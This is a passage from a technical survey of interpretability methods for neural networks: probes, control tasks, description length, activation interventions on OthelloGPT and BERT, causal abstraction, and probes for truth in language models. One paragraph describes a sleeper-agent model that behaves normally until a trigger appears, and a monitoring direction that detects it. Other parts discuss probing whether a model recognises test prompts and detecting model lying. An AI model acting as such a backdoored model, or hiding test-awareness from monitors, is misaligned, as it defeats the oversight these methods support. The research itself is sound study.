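For example, suppose Alice sends 16 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 4, 4 and 8. The first block takes 4 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 90 percent, that block takes about 0.6 bits. If it gives each correct label in the third block a probability of 99 percent, that block takes about 0.1 bits. The total is about 4.7 bits instead of 16. With a probe that reached the same accuracy only after seeing all 16 labels, the total would still be 16 bits.

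Voita and Titov used ELMo and a large probe with two hidden layers. Sending the real part-of-speech tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. With a probe on the first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random tags took 515. On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for the random tags than for the real ones, at 96.3 percent against 93.7. But the random tags still took more kilobits, 302 against 173. The probe can find the pattern in the real tags early, while it has to learn the random ones word by word.

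Another method penalizes the probe's weights directly and removes unneeded units. Each hidden layer started with 1,000 units and kept between 33 and 75 when the probe learned the real tags, and between 137 and 481 when it learned the random ones.

Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second experiment on parts of speech, a probe reached 97.8 percent accuracy on a trained layer and 95.7 percent on a random one, but the code for the labels was one and a half times as long with the random layer. Using the activations usually shortens the code by less than the mutual information between the activations and the labels, because the probe has to learn the pattern first. Description length therefore measures how usable the information's format is for a particular kind of probe.

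### Properties that a task does not need

A network may hold information in a convenient format without needing it for anything. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one network on 69,652 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help it choose an answer. They trained a second network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, and then probed both for tense.

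In one architecture, a probe for tense was 82.8 percent accurate on a network whose task did not require tense and 82.9 percent accurate on one whose task did. Guessing would give 50 percent. Probes for whether the subject or the object was singular gave similar results. The tense probe could not have memorised the words that indicated tense in its test set, because they did not appear in its training set.

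Most of this information came from the word vectors, which the researchers had taken from an earlier model. "Walked" and "walks" already had different vectors, and training did not require the network to remove the difference. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 63 percent for both networks.

The selection was imperfect, because the automatic method for identifying tense agreed with existing labels only 89 percent of the time. But Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which they could be certain that a feature had no bearing on the answer. The network read two strings of letters and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a *c* considerably better than chance,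 though less well when the network was smaller.

These experiments show that a network can encode information its task doesn't require. So even if a probe can read tense from a network, it doesn't follow that the network needs tense for its task. The experiments don't show that the network left the information unused. Testing that would take an intervention.

### Reading the wrong property

A probe can also pass all the controls described so far while tracking a different property from the one in its labels. For example, the probe for truth that reads the common-assertion unit scores 100 percent on the 90 statements where truth and common assertion agree. If each statement gets a random label instead, the probe scores at chance on new statements, about 50 percent, so its selectivity is as high as it can be. The description length is short because the probe needs only one unit, and an untrained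 network is unlikely to have such a unit.

A different control, run on the full set of 100, would show that this probe does not track truth. The researcher shuffles the truth labels among the 50 commonly asserted statements, and separately among the other 50. Of the commonly asserted statements, 45 are still labeled "true", so a probe that reads the unit still gets 90 percent. A probe that tracked truth would do worse after the shuffle. On the smaller set of 90, the shuffle changes nothing, because every statement within a group has the same label.

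*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this kind of control to two openly available language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether an activation from the model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch it into another run. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. To test for this, the control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The probes therefore use some information besides position, though the control can't identify it.

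A researcher can shuffle labels this way only for an alternative she has thought of. To find others, she has to test the probe on inputs that differ from its training examples. For instance, when truth probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, the failure shows that the training examples did not distinguish truth from other properties.

Success on new kinds of input is better evidence, but it can still mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. The researchers computed a direction from the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. These examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the direction separated triggered from ordinary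 inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to how far apart the two sets of inputs were, so many directions would have separated them. The direction could therefore be useful in a monitor, but its success is weak evidence that it represents danger.

### Agreement between models

Some researchers compare the activations of two networks with each other instead of with labels. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models' activations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even if one model processes images and another text, because the models approach a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. Their evidence was that inputs with similar activations in one model tend to have similar activations in the other, and that this agreement increases with scale.

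Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two common practices exaggerate this agreement. One is to compare raw scores for networks of different widths. Suppose two networks have activations of $d_x$ and $d_y$ numbers that are entirely unrelated, and a researcher compares them on $n$ inputs. If all the numbers are uncorrelated with variance 1, the expected size of the matrix $C$ of covariances between the two networks is

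$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert C \rVert^2\big] = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

Each pair of numbers has a small covariance by chance, and wider networks have more pairs. Widening both networks from 512 to 4,096 numbers multiplies the total by 64. The usual score, centred kernel alignment, corrects for part of this growth, but its baseline still rises with width.

The other practice is to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

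To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and recompute the score many times. They set a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated activations would rarely exceed, for instance 5 percent of the time. For a score $s$ with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

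A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4, and zero if it is 0.6. If the researchers report the best match over all layers, they also take the best match in every shuffled comparison.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with text. Before the correction, the correlation between linear kernel alignment and the language model's capability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, and alignment no longer rose systematically with model size. But the correlation for a measure of shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. This measure finds the ten inputs closest to each input in both networks and counts how many are the same. About 1 percent would match by chance, however wide the networks are. More capable models therefore increasingly match in which inputs are close together, but not in the distances between them. The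 researchers call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) explains the disagreement by ordering the criteria for alignment from weaker to stronger. The Platonic hypothesis is that representations agree by the strongest criterion, but the evidence for it is that they share neighbours, which is one of the weaker criteria.

Landau and Keren describe Gröger and colleagues' correction as a finding about chance correlations between activations and target properties, but Gröger and colleagues compared networks only with each other. Probes have a related problem, because a linear probe on 512 numbers can usually fit any set of yes-or-no labels for 100 statements perfectly. A perfect score on the probe's training examples is therefore no evidence that the network represents the property.

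Landau and Keren also argue that even real agreement between models doesn't determine what their states represent. For example, two models trained on human writing might both develop a unit that responds to commonly asserted statements. They would then group statements in nearly the same way, including false statements that people believe.

### Success, error and failure

If a simple probe predicts a property on new inputs, the activations meet the information criterion. If the probe also does much better than it does on random labels, and better than on an untrained network, that is good evidence that training put the information into a usable format. But these comparisons don't test whether the network's later layers use the information. In the two-unit network, unit $b$ would pass them all even though it has no effect on the output. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes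 to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with interventions.

Probes also can't show by themselves that a network has misrepresented something, because a wrong prediction may be the probe's own mistake. Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probes, for example, often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Their linear probes made this kind of mistake much less often on the same activations. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probes combined a sign of plurality with a sign that the word was a name.

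Failed probes are also easy to misread as evidence that the model lacks the information. Suppose an auditor trains a linear probe to detect whether a prompt looks like a test, and it does no better than chance. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in a standard transformer, the last activation almost certainly determines the whole prompt, so it also determines whether the prompt looks like a test. The failure shows only that this probe, with this training data, could not extract the information at the layer and position the auditor chose.

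Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. This is reasonable if the probe can extract anything the rest of the network can, because then the network can't be using information the probe fails to find. A linear probe on an early layer can extract far less than the later layers, which can perform many nonlinear steps. The auditor can check whether her probe missed something by asking the model directly whether prompts look like tests. If it answers correctly, it must have extracted the information somewhere, and she should try other layers or a different kind of probe.

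## What interventions on activations establish

To learn whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in an activation, a researcher has to change that activation while the network runs. She then checks whether the output changes, and whether it changes as it should if the activation represented that information.

### Three ways to change an activation

To *erase* a property, the researcher trains a linear probe for it, removes from every activation the part along the probe's direction, and trains a new probe on what is left. She repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Then she passes the altered activations to the later layers and measures how much worse the output gets.

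To *swap* activations, she needs two inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher saves an activation from this run, gives the model "The Colosseum is in", and puts the saved activation in the corresponding place. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation matters for recalling where a landmark is. She can also swap only the part that lies along a direction $v$ of length 1:

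$$\tilde{h}_B = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Here $h_A$ is the activation from the Eiffel Tower run and $h_B$ the one from the Colosseum run.

Steering, or *adding* a direction, requires no second input. The experimenter takes a direction found with a probe and adds a multiple of it to the activations at one or more layers.

### Editing OthelloGPT's board

The best-known interventions of this kind are on OthelloGPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each given only as a list of squares. On new games, its most probable move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained copy.

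Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than their 27 percent error rate on an untrained network. The 1.7 percent error rate mentioned earlier came from probes with one hidden layer, applied to the network's seventh layer. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe was still wrong on about 26 percent of squares, so the probes could not simply have computed the board from the moves.

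To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited one square at a time. Suppose they wanted to turn a white disc on E6 black. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation $h$ by gradient descent until the probe reported the altered board $B'$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L\big(p(h), B'\big)}{\partial h}$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probe's prediction, $L$ measures how far it is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They made this change at the latest move and repeated it at every layer from the fourth onwards. Changing a single layer was unlikely to work, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still fit the old board. In one case the paper illustrates, the network restored the original disc at the next layer.

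The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the altered board, so the researchers could test an exact prediction. If the altered board allowed $N$ moves, they took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them, so each wrong move counted as two errors. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, or about one wrong move in every 17 cases. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

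Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which squares mattered for a given move. They changed each square's state in turn and measured how far the probability of the network's preferred move fell. The squares that mattered most were the ones that made the move legal. Someone who understood the rules would predict this result, so it is good evidence that the later layers use the state of each square as information about that square.

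### "Mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with only 75 percent for the best linear probe trained on black and white.

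A disc's colour is determined by whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black if $mt = 1$. No linear probe can compute that product from $m$ and $t$, just as none could detect whether two numbers match in the earlier example. A nonlinear probe can compute it, so Li and colleagues' probes probably succeeded partly because they computed the colour themselves.

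Editing the board also became simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square to the activation at every layer. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction.

| Average errors per case | No edit | Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

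The network doesn't rely on the board alone. From about the thirtieth move, it often computes the full set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can first recover the whole board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the board in the network's activations still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to refine it.

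### World model or local rules?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates a "world model" of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues looked at how the network carries out each step. Their best guess is that it applies many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board.

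One such rule is roughly "if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, move B4, C4 and D4 towards *yours*". This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and the network then needs several more layers to correct those squares. Lin and colleagues also listed 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. In three of the middle layers, they found single neurons that detected 75 percent of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons usually had little effect, lowering the probability of the relevant move by 1.5 percent on average in layers 3 to 6. Their interim report does not rule out that the network has also learned a compact algorithm.

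Commenters on the report questioned the contrast between rules and algorithms. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and if a machine did them all at once, they would look like unrelated rules. Another commenter noted that a transformer can't update the board move by move, because a game lasts up to 60 moves, the network has eight layers, and no layer can start from the finished board of the previous move. A network of this shape may not be able to do much better than use many overlapping rules.

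Even local rules need states that track the board, so whether the same board always leads to the same state matters more for a representation claim. *From States to Dynamics* describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games, of which Li and colleagues had only about 140,000. This network predicts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones also makes most of the games it produces invalid. The version trained on random games does not have this problem. "The position on the board" is therefore at best an incomplete description of what the championship network's states represent.

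Other recent work adds more to the evidence that networks contain information about the board than to the evidence that they use it. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy without supervision, and found that the models had learned similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model. The similarity makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network, but it doesn't show that any of the seven relies on the board. *From States to Dynamics* finds that linear probes can distinguish legal from illegal moves, and leaves later work to test whether pushing an activation towards "illegal" changes what the network plays.

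### Amnesic probing

OthelloGPT used the information that the probes found, but networks don't always use such information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. In their main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so it was right 94 percent of the time before anything was erased.

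| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after erasing the property | Word prediction after erasing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
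| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase far more often than chance, but erasing this information did not hurt the network's performance. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, and random erasure explains fewer than five of those. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy in finding a property did not predict how much erasing it hurt performance. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but they are enough to show that we can't infer from a probe's accuracy that the network uses the information.

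Elazar and colleagues also checked whether erasing one property removed others that go with it, by giving BERT the correct label back and retraining its final step. This fully restored word prediction for the 12 parts of speech, so the lost labels could account for the damage. For grammatical relations, it brought accuracy back to only 74 percent. Erasing that property had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and erasing as many at random did nearly as much harm, so this row of the table is weak evidence about grammar.

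The mistakes a model makes after information is erased can also help show how it used that information. In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid each word from BERT and erased information about parts of speech. Accuracy on determiners, such as "the" and "a", fell from 82 to 17 percent, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34. There are few determiners, so knowing that the missing word is one of them narrows the choice much more than knowing that it is a noun. Without this information, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect these errors if BERT had used the erased information as information about parts of speech.

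An erasure can do no damage even if the network uses the erased information. BERT may have used phrase boundaries before the last layer, and erasing the boundaries from the middle layers made predictions worse when the words were hidden. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had evidently recovered most of the information from what was left.

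### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also succeed through a hidden pathway, as in the earlier example of a network with three copies of the same information. Makelov and colleagues explain how this happens when a researcher replaces an activation's component along one direction with the component from another input. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $(u, d)$. The first is 1 when some fact holds and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the output if it varied, but it is always 0. The activation is $(1, 0)$ for input $A$, where the fact holds, and $(-1, 0)$ for input $B$, where it doesn't, and the network gives the same answer to both.

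Now the researcher swaps along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the formula adds $(1,1)$ to the activation for $B$:

$$\tilde{h}_B = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1 and the output changes, as though the later layers had used the fact. But swapping the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$, and the output stays the same. The diagonal combines the first number, which varies but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but never varies without an intervention. Makelov and colleagues call the second a *dormant* direction.

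Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a real model, on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and Tom went to the school, Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". They searched one layer for a direction whose swap would change the answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports from their results that swapping the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while swapping everything in the layer increased it by 8 percent.

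The same mechanism may explain why, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023, editing a layer's weights can change a model's answers about a fact whether or not the fact seems to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to a swap along one direction, so it can also work by activating a dormant pathway.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. They have a point, because one can also describe the example by saying that the diagonals $u + d$ and $u - d$ both carry the fact, and that their effects on the output always cancel. The swap then reveals a real influence that the other diagonal normally hides. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent, but they doubt that networks really contain so many pairs of cancelling representations. Their results suggest that there would be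 such a pair in almost every layer of a certain type that lies between two parts of a network that exchange information.

The better description depends on the claim. Someone who wants to control a model may not care whether the pathway is normally active. But the claim that the network *uses* a state to represent a fact is meant to help explain its ordinary behaviour, and in the example the output would be the same even if the fact never reached this layer.

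Researchers can guard against the mistake by also swapping the whole activation, but they have to interpret the comparison carefully. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that even the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated as genuine had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at the same place. Checking that the edited activation is a normal size doesn't help, because a swap along one direction never moves an activation further than a swap of the whole activation. The Othello edits are less exposed to the problem because Nanda and colleagues took their directions from probes trained only to predict the board state, and so didn't select them for their effect on the moves.

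### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is a precise way of saying that a network implements an algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's intermediate variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always have the same effect on the output.

For example, an algorithm for choosing between "is" and "are" might first compute $z$, whether the subject is plural, and then pick the verb. To test whether a network implements it, a researcher proposes a reversible map $\tau$ that turns an activation into $z$ and a remainder $r$. She then takes $z$ from input $A$ and the remainder from input $B$, and converts them back into an activation:

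$$\tilde{h}_B = \tau^{-1}(z_A, r_B)$$

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If $\tau$ only rotates the activation and $z$ is one of the resulting coordinates, swapping $z$ is the same as swapping along a direction.

The definition doesn't limit how complicated $\tau$ may be. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed and that each input has its own activation at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes the second assumption realistic for language models. The proof also assumes that for every possible answer, some activation would make the later layers produce it, that there are enough unused activations to construct the match, and that the network and the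 algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

An algorithm that nobody would expect a network to use shows why the result holds. Let $z$ be 1 if the sentence has an even number of letters and −1 if it has an odd number, and let $s$ be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The algorithm computes $z$ and $r = zs$, and answers "are" if $zr = 1$. Since $zr = s$, the algorithm is always right. A map without limits can work like a lookup table. It can identify the sentence from its activation, count the letters, and for every swap choose an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. The network would then pass every test, even though only the map counted letters.

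Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice. They took language models with random weights, which can't identify indirect objects, and trained nonlinear maps between the models and an algorithm for that task. The maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, but that assumes that networks store their variables linearly. If a linear map fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong variables, as happened when researchers looked for black and white pieces in OthelloGPT. If it succeeds, she may have found a dormant pathway, because even a swap along a single direction, which is linear, can activate one. She can learn more by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network and by testing the map on inputs it was not fitted to, since a lookup table would have no entries for them.

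### A procedure in five stages

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, published in May 2026, proposes an order of work that would prevent some of these mistakes:

1. Write down the hypotheses, and what would count as success or failure, before collecting any data.
2. Extract candidate features from the activations.
3. Intervene on the candidates to see which of them affect the output as predicted.
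4. Repeat the tests on reworded inputs and other unfamiliar material.
5. Measure how often the features would mislead someone who used them to monitor a system.

Munigety tried the procedure on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using the indirect object identification task. The candidate directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. For each of 16 names, one direction was strongly active when the name was the right answer and weakly active when it was the other name in the sentence. Erasing one of these directions lowered the model's preference score for that name by an average of 0.67, from about 3.8, and had almost no effect on its preference for other names. The directions therefore had the predicted effect, but most of the preference remained after the erasure.

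Munigety also erased fifteen directions at once, and the model still chose the right name 98 percent of the time. He concludes that the model has other pathways for the task. That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it. The ten strongest directions belong to ten different names, so most of the erased directions would have been irrelevant to any one sentence. He also finds that erasing a direction had less effect the more selective the direction was. With only ten directions, the correlation he reports (−0.56) could easily be due to chance.

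The fourth stage gave the most useful result. Munigety reworded the sentences to the pattern "After Mary and Tom arrived at the school, it was Tom who handed a book to". The directions remained nearly as active as before, but erasing one reduced the preference by only 0.42, compared with 0.89 on the original wording. Probing the new sentences without intervening would have missed this difference. Researchers who have shown that a model uses a state in one kind of sentence should therefore repeat the intervention, not just the probe, before extending the claim to another kind.

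### What a clean intervention leaves open

Suppose an intervention passes all these checks: it changes the output as predicted, doesn't depend on a dormant pathway or an elaborate map, and works on new kinds of input. The state then meets the information and use criteria. It meets the misrepresentation criterion only partly, because the researcher introduced the error herself.

OthelloGPT would be a good place to look for natural errors, because its rules sometimes give wrong results and it occasionally predicts an illegal move. A researcher could collect those cases, find the squares where the probe disagrees with the real board, and correct them in the activations. If the model then predicted a legal move instead, the original state would have misrepresented the board by Harding's test.

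Even then, we would not know for certain what the state represents. On a strict causal theory, OthelloGPT's states might represent sequences of moves rather than discs on a board. Li and colleagues found good evidence against this by editing activations to match boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. No legal history fits such an activation, but the board description still predicted the network's moves almost perfectly.

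Choosing between descriptions that fit every edit equally well is harder. Adding the "mine" direction on black's turn also makes the disc black, so we can't tell from the effect on the moves whether the state represents "mine" or "black". Nanda and colleagues prefer "mine" because it makes the code linear and some parts of the network attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. They admit that such preferences depend partly on the observer. If a network computing gravity had a neuron whose value was the square of a distance, one could call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear one of distance squared.

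The choice matters more in practice for the unit that tracks what people commonly assert. Suppose a network answers "true" or "false" based on this unit's activation. If a researcher swaps the activation between a true statement that people often assert and a false one that they rarely assert, the network's answers will switch whether the unit represents truth or common assertion.

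## Probes for truth and belief

Probing for truth is harder than probing for the state of an Othello board. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled, and the true ones share many other properties, such as being repeated by people and appearing in reference books. A probe that separates them from falsehoods could be relying on any of these properties. Researchers have kept trying because a probe for what a model represents as true would let an auditor compare that with what the model outputs.

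### Training on true and false statements

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) argued that a language model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true, because the text that follows depends on it. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to explain that this is an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to go on to other planets. A model with such a record could still write falsehoods, because it produces one word at a time and can't take any back. For example, after the words "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

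Azaria and Mitchell looked for this record by collecting 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, so hydrogen might get the atomic number 34. They ran the statements through OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook, trained a nonlinear probe on the activations for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. In the best layer they tried, the probe classified 71 percent of the statements correctly on average, ranging from 61 percent for animals to 81 percent for cities. The same kind of probe on BERT's activations scored only 54 percent, so the wording carried little information about which statements were true. Asking OPT whether the statements were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, also gave 54 percent.

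Holding out a topic is a sensible control, but the statements on all six topics were alike in other ways. For example, hardly any contained the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers, and then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

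| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, with no set of negations in training | Negated facts, after training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

A probe that tracked truth should have scored about as well on the negated facts as on the originals. A probe that ignored "not" would have given each negated fact the same label as its original, and would have been right only about 18 percent of the time. The actual scores fell between these two. The probes may have relied partly on how closely the words in a statement go together, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together whether or not the statement contains "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training statements.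 A better probe might still find a representation of truth in LLaMA.

### Searching without labels

Labels also limit a probe to what the labelers know. If the labelers share a misconception, the probe will learn it too. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels by relying on logic. "Yes" and "no" can't both be the correct answer to a clear question, so a probe for truth should classify one as true and the other as false.

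For each question $q_i$, such as "Are cats mammals?", they made one text $x_i^+$ that ends in "Yes" and another, $x_i^-$, that ends in "No". They recorded an activation for each. From every "Yes" activation they subtracted the average "Yes" activation, and they did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. They then trained a linear probe $p$ to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

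The first term is the *consistency loss*, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. If both are 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate.

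Averaged over ten datasets and five models, this method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one label, were correct 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. In another test, the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, as if it were imitating the mistakes, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggested that the method had found information about the correct answers that the model's own answers did not reflect.

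Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, whether or not it has to do with knowledge. Let $h(q_i)$ be 1 if question $q_i$ has the property, such as having an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$ gives two probabilities that add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. In this example, the probe has the lowest possible loss even though its output depends only on whether the question has an even number of letters.

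The proof shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe might be unable to compute the property, or training might find a probe for truth first. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, which is chance. Many of the probes perfectly predicted the added word instead.

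In another experiment, the researchers added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to the prompt, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a third experiment, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion but explained that she disliked capitalism and always misclassified texts about companies. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave her wrong answer for texts about companies and the right answer for all others.

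Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected matching words rather than Alice's opinion. If she thinks a review is positive, the prompt that ends in "positive" contains a matching pair of words and the one that ends in "negative" does not, so a probe that detects matching words would give the same answers. The experiment therefore shows that the method missed the reviewer's opinion, but it doesn't show what the method found instead.

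The consistency loss may have contributed little to the results. A standard statistical method that finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most, and ignores consistency, made similar predictions. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem even if more logical requirements are added. States that track what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe are useful for predicting text from the internet, and those beliefs are also fairly consistent. Burns had suggested that there would be few such states, so a researcher could examine them one by one. But the researcher would still need something besides logic to tell which one was the model's own view.

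### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to labelled statements and chose them more carefully. They used simple, uncontroversial statements that the models were very likely to understand, and paired several sets with their opposites. For instance, one set contained statements about which country a city is in, and another contained the same statements negated with "not". They also built a set of non-factual texts with probable or improbable endings, to check whether a probe meant to detect truth was detecting plausible text instead.

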